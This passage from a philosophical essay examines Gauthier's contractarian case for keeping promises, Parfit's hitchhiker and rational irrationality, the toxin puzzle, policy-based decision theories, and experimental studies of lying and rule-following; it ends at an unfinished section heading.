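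In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden suggests a different way to understand how constrained maximisers reason. He imagines two footballers who must move in the same direction, without speaking, for one to pass to the other. If both go left there is a 10 percent chance of a goal, if both go right there is an 11 percent chance, and otherwise there is none. A player who asks what *he* should do, given what he expects of his teammate, has no decisive reason to go right, because right is better only if his teammate goes right too. If the players ask what *they* should do, the answer is clearly that both should go right. Economists call this *team reasoning*, and Sugden sees constrained maximisation as a version of it, although Gauthier used ordinary individual reasoning for problems like the footballers'. Team reasoning would explain why two constrained maximisers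 don't wait for each other, but it would not persuade a Foole, who has no wish to think as a member of the team.

Sugden also defends Gauthier against the charge that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational by definition. He takes the utility numbers to represent what each player would choose if the decision were theirs alone. On this reading, the numbers describe what the players want but don't determine how they should choose when they interact.

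It is also unclear what a constrained maximiser's disposition is. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes two possibilities. It may be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or the effect of hypnosis, that makes her cooperate even though she would prefer to defect. Her cooperation then hardly seems voluntary, and Parfit's objection that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts applies directly. Or it may be a new preference for cooperating with like-minded people. If such cooperation is worth an extra 0.5 to her, she gets 1.1 from it and only 1 from cheating, so she does what she most wants and isn't constraining herself. MacIntosh thinks the second interpretation fits better with most of what Gauthier says. If he is right, Gauthier has given people a reason to change their utility functions, and anyone who does so no longer faces a conflict between pursuing her goals and keeping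 her word.

A more practical problem is that large groups often cannot exclude cheats. In Uzan-Milofsky's example, athletes agree not to take steroids, but one begins to suspect a single rival of breaking the agreement. He cannot run clean against the honest athletes and on steroids against the suspect, because they are all in the same race. Similarly, a tax evader can use the roads as easily as anyone else. Uzan-Milofsky adds that a system for excluding cheats might cost so much that Gauthier would have gained little by doing without Hobbes's enforcement.

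### Agreements that nobody made

So far the agreement has been a real one, like the promise to deliver a bicycle, but Gauthier wants to justify much more than keeping promises. He holds that the rules of morality are the ones rational people *would* accept if they bargained over the terms of living together, though almost nobody has ever taken part in such a bargain.

Gauthier also limits what the imaginary bargainers may count as their own when bargaining begins. His "Lockean proviso", adapted from John Locke's theory of property, forbids a person to improve his own position by making someone else worse off than she would have been in his absence. It does allow him to harm others where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off himself. A thief therefore cannot count the buyer's bicycle as his own when the bargaining starts.

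An obvious objection is that an agreement binds only the people who made it, and nobody made this one. A man who would have agreed in January to pay €900 a month for a flat owes the landlord nothing in June if the landlord never asked him. Gauthier needs to explain why this hypothetical agreement binds people when others like it don't.

In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), Gauthier replies that a real bargain among all the members of a society is impossible, and that following the principles they would have chosen brings the society as close as it can get to a voluntary association. A person who cares only about his own payoff need not care about this ideal, attractive as it is. Gauthier could also point out that a shared idea of fair terms saves people from haggling over every deal, which benefits even an egoist. But that benefit gives an egoist a reason to use those terms only with actual partners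 who use them too, not a reason to follow the results of a hypothetical bargain.

The objection does less damage to Gauthier's case for keeping promises. The seller did agree to deliver the bicycle, and the translucency argument, if it works, applies to her without any imaginary bargain. Gauthier needs the imaginary bargain for duties that don't come from a promise, such as not lying to a stranger who asks for directions.

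### The strong and the weak

Because Gauthier bases morality on mutual advantage, people who have little to offer get little protection from it. Suppose a powerful man can get most of what he wants from weaker people without any agreement, so that joint defection is worth 0.55 to him and joint cooperation 0.6. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the first term of Gauthier's condition is 0.45/0.05 = 9 and the second is 0.55/0.05 = 11. The powerful man should constrain himself only if *p* is more than 20 times *q*, compared with 2.5 times in the earlier example.

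People who are bad at reading others have a similar problem. A skilled fraudster may have good reason to deal honestly with an experienced merchant but not with a confused old man, even if both have the same amount of money. Somebody who can offer nothing, such as a person with a very severe disability or a person not yet born, is left out of the bargain.

*Morals by Convention* describes a rich man who would barely notice if a starving woman took the crumbs from his table. The proviso does not require him to let her have them, because he has not made her worse off than she would have been without him. One reply is that such extreme inequality probably arose because someone broke the proviso or the terms of fair bargaining. That may often be true, but the theory has no method for correcting past wrongs, and it still would not require the rich man to give her anything if her poverty came from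 a bad harvest.

Gauthier has another reply, which is that people are not confined to self-interest. He expects those who live under fair and mutually beneficial arrangements to come to care about the others who take part in them, and he expects upbringing to make them feel guilty when they cheat. Nothing in his theory prevents the rich man from feeding the woman because he is sorry for her. This is a fair description of many people. But he wanted a morality that would bind people regardless of what they happen to care about, and the weak would be depending on exactly that. (Other critics say that self-interest would be the wrong kind of reason to treat her well even if it always gave the right answer.)

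A defender could accept the limit and say that Gauthier has explained why roughly equal parties should keep their agreements, but duties to the helpless need a separate explanation. This seems the most defensible version of his view, although it gives up his hope of deriving all of morality from rational choice.

### What Gauthier changed

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier defended the book against its critics for several years but stopped in 1993, having already abandoned several of its main points. One of them was minimax relative concession. *Morals by Convention* notes that he moved to a principle closer to John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains.

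He also came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model of the Foole's challenge. He turned to the *assurance game*, in which each party likes joint cooperation best but would rather defect than cooperate alone. Nobody gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, so the difficulty is trusting that the partner will. Uzan-Milofsky describes how Gauthier gradually stopped writing about utility and maximisation in the 1990s and wrote about deliberation instead. Gauthier drew on Edward McClennen's idea of the resolute agent, who adopts a plan and carries it out without recalculating at every step.

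In *Twenty-Five On*, Gauthier still treats morality as a system of rules that rational agents would endorse, but he replaces constrained maximisation with what he calls Pareto optimisation. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Joint defection in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test. On the new view, rational people who interact look for a Pareto-optimal outcome that shares the gains fairly, and do their part if they expect the others to do theirs. The fairness requirement is essential because exploiting a cooperator is also Pareto-optimal. Any alternative that made her better off would make the exploiter worse off.

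Gauthier no longer has to argue that a maximiser would choose, on maximising grounds, to stop maximising. But the new argument, unlike the 1986 one, does not start from a conception of rationality that the Foole shares. Gauthier can say that a group of people who reason in the new way will all do better than a group of straightforward maximisers, but the Foole can agree and still hope to be the only maximiser in the group.

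## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying after the benefit has been received

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests Gauthier's argument on a case where someone needs another person's trust only once. A man's car breaks down in a desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He is carrying no money, so he can pay only when they arrive, and by then he will gain nothing by paying. He always does what is best for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. The driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert.

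Philosophers call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. In many later versions the traveller will die if the driver leaves him. Both would gladly exchange the lift for the reward, but they fail to make the deal because both know the traveller will have no reason to pay once he is safe.

### How well the driver has to read him

Suppose that rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller, the fare is 100, and his utility equals his payoff. The driver judges correctly with probability *a* whether he is someone who pays. If he is, she rescues him with probability *a* and he ends up with 900. If he isn't, she rescues him only when she misjudges him, and he keeps the full 1,000. It is better to be a payer when

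900a > 1,000(1 − a)

which means whenever *a* is above 1,000/1,900, or about 0.53. If the driver is only guessing, a payer expects 450 and a non-payer 500. At an accuracy of 0.6, the payer expects 540 and the non-payer 400.

The threshold is low because the fare is small compared with the value of being rescued. A fare of 500 would raise it to about 0.67. At the original fare, if the driver detects lies no better than the people in Bond and DePaulo's review, a payer expects 549 and a non-payer 530. The traveller therefore has a slight reason to be a payer even if the driver is a fairly poor judge of character. Gauthier's bargainers usually needed much better judges because they gained so much more from cheating than from cooperating.

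But this compares two kinds of traveller before the driver has decided. At his front door, the traveller has already received the 1,000 and can either keep all of it or give up 100. Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to be a payer, it is also rational to pay. Parfit thinks it can be rational to be a payer even if paying is irrational.

### The robber and the drug

Parfit separates the two questions with a story about a robbery, based on the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber tells a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the man's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber may carry out his threat if the man refuses, but he may also kill the family after getting the gold, so that they can't identify his car. The man has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational,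 and he drinks it. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and would therefore like him to kill them. Threats don't work on someone in this state, so the robber can only run.

Parfit says that taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, although what the man does under its influence is very irrational. He calls this *rational irrationality*. The case is a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, then acting on it cannot be irrational.

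Gauthier replied that the mad behaviour is useful, since it convinces the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story to meet this reply. The robber now watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view these acts are rational, because they result from a disposition that it is good for the man to have. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

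The example is convincing against a principle that covers every useful disposition, but the traveller at his door knows what he is doing and can explain why he decided to do it. A defender of Gauthier could limit the principle to dispositions that work through a person's own reasoning, which would exclude the drug.

Another of Parfit's examples, closer to the traveller's case, is Kate, a writer who thinks it rational to do whatever will make her happiest. Her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. Without this desire her work would bore her, and she would be less happy overall. She regards each bout of overwork as voluntary and irrational, but also as the result of a desire that she would be foolish to lose. A traveller could see paying the fare in the same way. He would pay, admit that paying is a mistake in terms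 of his own interests, and be glad to be the sort of person who pays anyway.

### The fatal threat

Gauthier changed his principle in response to another of Parfit's cases. Two people live on a desert island, and each can read the other's intentions. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave's only escape is to become someone who ignores all threats, because it would be pointless to threaten such a person. He succeeds, and the change was a very good bet. Then the bomb's owner has a momentary lapse and threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut, and the former slave knows the threat is real.

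Gauthier at first held a principle, which Parfit labels (A), that it is rational for someone to act on a disposition if he acquired it because he reasonably believed that this would make his life go better. The threat-ignorer reasonably believed this, so (A) implies that he should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted this conclusion for a time.

He then moved to (B), which adds that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. A man who is about to die because of his disposition no longer believes this, so (B) doesn't require him to refuse.

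Parfit therefore adds that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Acquiring the disposition has been good for him on the whole, even if it kills him today, so (B) again implies that he should refuse. Parfit asks why a past benefit should matter now. He also points out that even Gauthier must agree that the man should get rid of the disposition if he can. It would be strange if it were also rational for him to act on the disposition and die as a result.

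Under the remaining option, (C), it is rational to act on a disposition if there is reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now. The threat-ignorer's disposition is about to kill him, so (C) allows him to hand over the coconut. But (C) gives the traveller no reason to pay. Being a payer helped him in the desert, but at his front door it only costs him 100. He would have a reason only if he were at that moment negotiating another lift with someone who could tell whether he would pay. (A) and (B), by contrast, support paying the fare, but they also support dying rather than handing over the coconut.

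Gauthier might say that the man should have acquired a more flexible disposition, such as ignoring threats unless ignoring them would be disastrous. But the owner of the bomb would then threaten disaster every time. Promises have the same problem, since a driver will not rely on a traveller who pays only when paying is good for him.

Another possible reply is that a truly trustworthy person cannot bring himself to break his word, and nobody can be irrational for failing to do the impossible. Parfit answers that this would also excuse a man who cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut. The man could have handed it over if his desires had been different, and Parfit holds that this is enough to make his refusal irrational.

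### Beliefs that it pays to have

Gauthier also argued that people do better if they believe his view. Someone who thinks it irrational to pay may be unable to promise sincerely, so the driver will leave him behind. In the original version of this argument, Gauthier started from the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. It is rational under that theory to believe Gauthier's view, since believing it would have better results. He concluded that his view is the true one.

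Parfit reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan that Gauthier's conclusion doesn't follow whether the self-interest theory is true or false. If the theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, its implication that we should believe Gauthier's view is no evidence for that view.

Gauthier later dropped this starting point and argued directly that people should accept his view because they would do better with it. Parfit replies that this argument has to assume that if it is in people's interests to believe certain acts are rational, the belief is true. Gauthier rejects this assumption. He imagines a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and says the beliefs would still be false. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is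 wearing a pink bow tie. At most, Gauthier has shown that belief in the rationality of keeping promises is a useful illusion.

Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence. He held that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, then retaliating is rational too, because a person cannot consistently adopt a policy and reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that the intention could be rational but denied that retaliation would be. Parfit sides with Lewis, arguing that such policies work through the intention or disposition and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". In the desert, the driver stops because of what she sees in the traveller's face, and his later payment does not cause her to stop. Parfit is right about the causal order, but it is disputed whether that is all that matters.

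### Plans that a person carries out

Gauthier had changed his account again by the time of *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he asks which way of deliberating best serves a person's aim that his life go well. His example is a farmer who needs a neighbour's help with the harvest next week and promises to help with the neighbour's harvest the week after. The farmer will then sell up and retire to Florida, where he won't meet anyone from the district again.

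The farmer would do best if he promised sincerely and then didn't help. This could happen, because people do change their minds, but he cannot plan it, since promising sincerely involves intending to keep the promise. His best available plan is to promise and then help. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to keep such a promise if doing so leaves the person better off than if he had never committed himself. The traveller has 900 if he commits and pays, and would have been left in the desert with nothing if he had not committed, so he should pay.

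Edward McClennen reaches a similar result in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) through what he calls *resolute choice*. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what he will want at each later stage and adopts only plans that he will then want to carry out. The sophisticated traveller foresees that he won't want to pay, so he doesn't get the lift. A resolute traveller decides to pay and later does so because that was the plan, even though he would keep the money if he considered that choice on its own. McClennen rejects the assumption that a person should make each later choice as if his decision problem had only just begun.

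The argument for resolute choice is that the man who pays at his door is better off than the sophisticated man, who is still in the desert. But at the door he is choosing between 900 and 1,000, not between 900 and the desert, and a defender of the self-interest theory will say that his earlier need for a lift is no reason to choose the smaller amount. Gauthier thinks a way of deliberating that leaves people in the desert cannot be the right way to pursue their aims. Parfit would answer that irrationality sometimes brings rewards, as it does in the robbery, and that this is no objection to a theory of rationality.

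### Changing one's goals

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, raises what he calls the reversion problem. Gauthier wants people to judge an act by whether it was useful to form the intention to do it. But the traveller still has his original goals, and once he is home, he can serve them better by forming a new intention to keep the money. If it was rational to adopt the intention to pay because it served his goals, it is now rational to replace it for the same reason. The driver can foresee this, so she won't stop.

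MacIntosh proposes that the traveller change his goals before he promises. Suppose he comes to value keeping this promise at 150. At his door, paying is then worth 1,050 to him and keeping the money only 1,000. The change served his old goals by getting him rescued, and paying serves his new ones. He has no reason to change back, because then he wouldn't pay, and he now wants to. MacIntosh adds that a fully rational person wouldn't need a pill or a hypnotist to make this change. Her desires would adjust when that was useful, as her beliefs adjust to new evidence.

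This last claim is hard to accept. Evidence changes people's minds without any effort, but seeing that a desire would be useful rarely produces it. Many philosophers would also call the manoeuvre bad faith, as MacIntosh expects. His solution avoids Parfit's objection that the act is against the agent's interests as the agent now sees them, but only by removing the conflict between the promise and the agent's goals.

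### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Another approach keeps the traveller's goals the same but has him choose between policies, which specify what to do in every situation that might arise. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have had the highest expected utility before it learned which situation it was in. For the traveller, a policy of paying is worth 900*a* and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000(1 − *a*), exactly as in the desert. He does not recalculate these values once he is safe, so he pays if the driver's accuracy is above 0.53.

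Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) supports paying for a related reason. They suggest that an agent should think of its decision as the output of a procedure, and ask what would follow if that procedure had a different output wherever anyone uses or predicts it. Suppose the driver predicts the traveller by working out how he will reason at his door. If his reasoning leads to keeping the money, she will usually have foreseen this and left him behind. In their version, the driver is right 99 percent of the time, the fare is $1,000 and rescue is worth $1,000,000. People who reason their way to paying expect $989,010, and people who reason their way to keeping the money expect $10,000. (Some philosophers use the same idea to argue for cooperation between people who reason alike.)

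The payment doesn't cause the driver to stop, but her prediction and the hitchhiker's payment both depend on how he reasons. This directly challenges Parfit's claim that the payment is only a side-effect. The argument is weaker if her prediction doesn't depend on his reasoning. If she goes by a blush that depends on his upbringing, for example, his reasoning at the door has no connection with her decision, and functional decision theory gives him no reason to pay.

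Policy-based theories face a problem like the coconut case. In a 2019 critique, the philosopher William MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she foresaw that the agent would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note saying that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box and dying, because agents who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. MacAskill thinks this is plainly the wrong choice for someone who knows the bomb is there. Defenders reply that nearly everyone with this policy saves $100, which is true but doesn't help an agent who does face the bomb.

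### The toxin puzzle

A person who thinks the traveller should pay may think so because the traveller owes the driver money. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which nobody owes anybody anything. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning. She can then change her mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

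She knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She therefore expects not to drink, so she doesn't really intend to. The contract forbids her to hire a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill her if she doesn't drink. Kavka concludes that people cannot form intentions at will. A person's reasons for acting limit what she can intend, much as evidence limits what she can believe.

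Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, compares the person in the toxin puzzle with a player of Newcomb's game. In that game, one box certainly contains a sum of money, and a predictor puts a larger sum in a second, closed box only if he foresees that the player will take the closed box alone. The player wants to have the temperament of someone who takes one box, and then to undergo an unplanned change of temperament and take both. The person in the toxin puzzle would also like an unplanned change, but she cannot plan one.

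On Parfit's view, she has excellent reason to make herself intend to drink, but drinking would still be irrational. Gauthier thinks she should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. He imagines her arranging to be tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth that will release the toxin in the morning. This would be worth an unpleasant night if it convinced the donor. Simply deciding to drink would spare her that night, so he thinks it must be at least as rational. But a person tied to a couch doesn't choose to drink, and the argument is about whether choosing to drink is rational. *On the Rationalist* rejects another defence of drinking, that an intention amounts to a promise to oneself, because it holds that intending to do something creates no such obligation.

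McClennen's resolute agent drinks because she planned to, although she would rather not be ill, whereas MacIntosh's agent drinks because by then she wants to. MacIntosh's agent has in effect become one of the "strange people" Kavka mentions, who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. An agent who follows functional decision theory drinks if the scanner detects how she will reason the next day. She has no reason to drink if it detects only a passing state of mind at midnight, unconnected to that reasoning.

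A small change to the puzzle separates Gauthier from the others. Suppose the scanner misses one sincere intention in a hundred, and the billionaire pays only people who intend to drink whether or not the money arrives. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, forming this intention and acting on it is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 10,000 = $980,000 on average. Suppose a woman forms the intention but the scanner misses it. By Gauthier's 1994 test she should not drink, because she would be ill for nothing and so worse off than if she had never committed herself. If she had foreseen this, she could not have formed the intention. A resolute agent whose plan covered this possibility would drink, as would an updateless agent if the scanner detects her policy. MacIntosh's agent would still want to drink, since her commitment did improve her chances. Although each of these three has a 1% chance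 of drinking the poison and receiving no money, they all expect to become much richer than someone who follows Gauthier.

### Promises and threats

The unpaid toxin-drinker is in the same position as someone whose threat has failed. Gauthier tells a story about two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if necessary. She threatens to let it decay if he stops. Suppose sharing the work is worth 3 to her, doing it all herself is worth 2, and a ruined lane is worth 0. If the threat has a 90 percent chance of working, and she would carry it out if it failed, making it is worth 2.7 on average, compared with 2 if she doesn't. The threat therefore looks like a good commitment to make, just as promising to pay did in the desert.

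Someone whose promise works has to keep it after receiving the benefit, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. Carrying it out then gives her 0, compared with the 2 she would have had if she had never made it. The traveller who pays is still 900 better off than if he had made no promise. Gauthier's test therefore supports keeping ordinary promises and opposes carrying out ordinary threats. Gauthier accepted that his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence had been mistaken.

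The test also rules out some useful promises. In Gauthier's example, the neighbour will help only in return for an unconditional promise. For the person promising, exchanging help has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing, while no exchange is worth 5. The promise is therefore worth making, since it yields 6.4 on average. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing, keeping the promise leaves the person who made it with 0 instead of 5. By Gauthier's test he should then break it, so he cannot sincerely make it.

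Gauthier deals with this by allowing people to commit themselves to general policies. Suppose the farmer has ten such neighbours and makes the same threat to each. If nine give in, she gains 9 and loses 2 by ruining the tenth lane, which leaves her 7 better off than if she had no policy of making threats. Carrying out the threat that failed is therefore rational. A policy of making risky promises can be rational for the same reason. The exception is what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. No past gains could make up for that, so a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat. Gauthier thus gives up a sharp distinction between promises and threats, and keeps only a limit on how much a person may lose by carrying out a single commitment.

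MacIntosh thinks that even this limit is unjustified. The person who keeps a promise and the person who carries out a threat both give up something they could have had, and he thinks they differ only in degree. In his nuclear example, a country that cannot threaten retaliation will certainly be attacked, while one that can will probably be safe. His own theory permits both kinds of commitment. The country's leader changes her goals so that she wants to retaliate if the threat fails, which makes retaliating rational by her new goals. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the theory, since she began by wanting to minimise harm and ends up adding to it.

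Resolute and updateless agents face the same problem whenever a threat was the best bet in advance. Their defenders can say that threats are often bad bets, because people have a reason to become immune to them. A driver benefits from recognising travellers who pay, whereas people who receive threats are better off if they are known to ignore them. Gauthier suggests that this might make threats altogether irrational among fully rational people. This may explain why such agents would seldom threaten each other, but an agent who threatens a threat-ignorer by mistake, as in the coconut case, still has to either abandon her policy or lose her life.

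A view can support keeping promises without supporting carrying out threats, but only by giving something up. Gauthier's test does this if he applies it to one commitment at a time, though it then can't justify carrying out deterrent threats or keeping the riskier promises. Parfit treats promises and threats alike. He holds that it can be rational to become someone who keeps promises or carries out threats, and irrational to act accordingly when the time comes. A moral view separates them more easily, because the driver has a claim to her fare, while nobody has a claim to see a threat carried out or a toxin drunk. Someone who would pay the driver but not drink the toxin is probably relying on the driver's claim, which is a reason to pay that the traveller's own goals don't supply.

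## The unobserved die roll: when honesty is itself something people want

Parfit's traveller cares only about what is best for himself, so nothing he wants gives him a reason to pay once he is home. But many people dislike lying even when nobody will find out, and economists have tried to measure how much money they will give up to avoid it.

### Rolling a die in private

In *Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013), students in Zurich each rolled a die in private and typed the result into a computer. A one paid 1 Swiss franc (then about 80 US cents), a two paid 2 francs and so on up to five, but a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They also asked the students to roll again afterwards to check that the die was fair, so nobody could learn the first roll from a die left on the desk.

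Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied. But a fair die lands on each number equally often, so the researchers could estimate how much lying there was in the whole group. Honest students would claim 2.5 francs on average, while students who cared only about money would all claim 5. The 389 students who played the basic version for the first time made these claims:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
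|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Actual claims | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

The average claim was about 3.52 francs, roughly 40 percent of the way from complete honesty to complete lying.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate the share of honest students from the share who claimed zero francs. Presumably nobody lies to get nothing, so the 6.4 percent who claimed zero were honest students who had rolled a six. Honest students roll each of the six numbers equally often, so their total share was about six times as large, or 39 percent. By a similar calculation, at most 22 percent would have claimed 5 francs whatever they rolled.

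Many students did neither. Far more than the expected sixth of the whole group claimed 4 francs, so some must have lied and still claimed less than the full 5. They may not have wanted to look greedy. To test this, the researchers let 34 other students choose an amount from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die. Of these, 85 percent took all 5, so this worry explains some of the restraint but probably not most of it.

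The pattern barely changed when the researchers tripled the payments, or when the leftover money went to another student instead of the experimenters. In one version, students took coins from an envelope, sealed the rest inside, and dropped it into a box by the door, so nobody could learn even how much they had claimed. They claimed about as much as students whose envelopes the experimenters could trace. Experience had a larger effect, with the share claiming 5 francs rising from 32 percent to 52 percent among 111 students who took part twice. Some of the first-time honesty may therefore have come from caution, or from not noticing how easy it was to cheat.

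### Ninety studies together

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with dice, coins and numbered chips. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, including children, bankers and nuns as well as students.

To compare games with different payments, Abeler and colleagues put all the claims on a scale where 0 is what honest people would earn on average and 1 is the most anyone could earn by lying. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The same average could come from a few people who lied as much as possible or from many who lied a little, so it doesn't show what share of people were honest. The Zurich students scored about 0.41, so they were less honest than most. The pattern for repeated reports also differed in the larger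 sample, where people who reported many times tended to claim less.

These results show that not everyone lies whenever it is safe and profitable, but they don't explain why. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out.

In one experiment, each participant drew a chip from an envelope and reported whether it was a low number or a 10, which paid more. When only 10 percent of the chips were 10s, about 39 percent of those who drew the low number lied. When 60 percent were 10s, about two thirds of those who drew the low number lied. The lie and the gain were the same in both cases, so a simple dislike of lying can't explain the difference. A concern for appearances can, because claiming a 10 is less suspicious when 10s are common.

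In another experiment, the computer recorded what each participant had drawn, although the researchers could not link the record to a name. People lied less than they did when no record existed. Abeler and colleagues compared these results with the predictions of many theories, and only two fit. Both assume that people want to be honest and also want to be seen as honest.

They also give a simple utility function of this kind, for a die game that pays from 1 to 6:

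U = r − c − θ × Λ(r)

*r* is the amount claimed, and *c* is the utility lost by lying, fixed at 3. Λ(r) is the share of people claiming that amount who are lying, and θ is how much the person minds the suspicion, which varies from 0 to 12. When everyone behaves this way, about 15 percent of those who claim 5 and about 37 percent of those who claim 6 are lying.

Suppose someone with a θ of 6 rolls a one. Telling the truth is worth 1 to her. Claiming 6 is worth 6 − 3 − 6 × 0.37, or about 0.8, and claiming 5 is worth 5 − 3 − 6 × 0.15, or 1.1. So she claims 5, much as some Zurich students claimed 4 francs when they could have had 5. Abeler and colleagues chose *c* and θ to fit the earlier results, so the good fit shows that these two motives could produce the observed behaviour, but not that the motives are exactly this strong.

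The results are a weaker answer to Hume's knave than they first appear, because some of the honesty in these games comes from the wish to be seen as honest. That wish depends on an audience, even one that can only suspect a lie. Without an audience, a person would be held back only by an aversion to lying that is the same whatever the size of the lie.

### Waiting at a red light

Most people think lying is wrong, so the die-roll experiments can't separate respect for a rule from respect for what the rule protects. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tried to separate the two by using a rule with no purpose. Their experiments involved 14,034 people, most of them Americans recruited online.

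Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light to a finishing line. They started with one dollar and lost 5 cents every second. The instructions said that they would earn most by going as fast as possible, but also that "the rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green", which took 12 seconds. Participants who went through the red light were not punished and did not hurt anyone.

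Even so, 70 percent waited. When participants first had to answer questions showing they understood what waiting would cost them, 58 percent waited. Another version replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross to remove any association with real roads, and 60 percent waited. On average, those who followed the rule gave up 48 percent of what they could have earned.

Much of this rule-following depended on what other people did. When Gächter and colleagues asked a separate group what they would do, 29 percent said they would wait if hardly anyone else did, compared with 56 percent if nearly everyone did. About 23 percent said they would wait regardless of what others did or thought. In another experiment, participants watched circles that replayed the moves of earlier players, and seeing six of them jump the light reduced waiting from 77 to 55 percent. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues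 (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, likewise found that seeing examples of rule-breaking led people to break rules more.

Giving the rule a purpose had a smaller effect. When jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, the share who waited rose only from 55 to 61 percent. Adding a 10 percent chance of losing all the money changed almost nothing, while a 90 percent chance raised the share to 78 percent.

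A sceptic could say that the participants were just doing what the experimenter asked. Gächter and colleagues reply that this is what they wanted to study, because all rules demand something of people. That is a fair answer for rules set by an authority, but the experiment is weaker evidence about promises between equals. The stakes were also under a dollar, and the researchers did not preregister their plans. Still, the results are hard to explain unless many people give some weight to a rule simply because it is the rule.

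### Honesty with a price

If lying makes a person uncomfortable, she may be maximising her own utility by being honest. Suppose a woman in the Zurich game values each franc at 1, and the discomfort of telling any lie, large or small, takes away 2. If she rolls a four, the truth is worth 4 to her and claiming 5 francs is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so she tells the truth. An observer who looked only at the money would say that she had sacrificed a franc for honesty, but she chose the option with the higher utility.

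But if she rolls a one, the truth is worth 1 and the lie is still worth 3, so she claims 5 francs. She also lies if she rolls a two or a six, and she is indifferent if she rolls a three. She lies whenever it would gain her more than 2 francs. If the experimenters tripled the payments, she would also lie after rolling a four, because the truth would be worth 12 and the lie 15 − 2 = 13.

This makes a preference for honesty less useful to other people than a firm rule would be. Suppose the bicycle seller would give up as much as €200 to avoid the discomfort of cheating a buyer. She will deliver a bicycle that she could sell elsewhere for €150, but not a motorcycle worth €5,000. MacIntosh's traveller, who came to value keeping his promise at 150, would pay a fare of 100 but not one of 200. The other party needs to know how strong the preference is, which is harder to read from someone's face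 than whether it exists.

A fixed cost like the woman's implies that people lie more as the reward grows, but the evidence for this is weak. In the pooled data, the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and Abeler and colleagues found that an extra dollar made almost no difference to the average claim. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, tested rewards from $1 to $50 in a single die game and also found no clear increase in lying. They then changed the game so that participants thought of a number before rolling and then reported whether the die matched it. Nobody could check these reports, and higher rewards did lead to more lying. This fits the idea that fear of looking like a liar had been holding some people back.

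Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also suggest that larger lies may feel worse. If each franc gained by lying caused the woman discomfort as bad as losing 1.2 francs, she would never lie in the game, however high the payments. Extending this to much larger sums would be rash, though, because $50 is little compared with what an embezzler or a dishonest heir can gain.

### Sympathy and commitment

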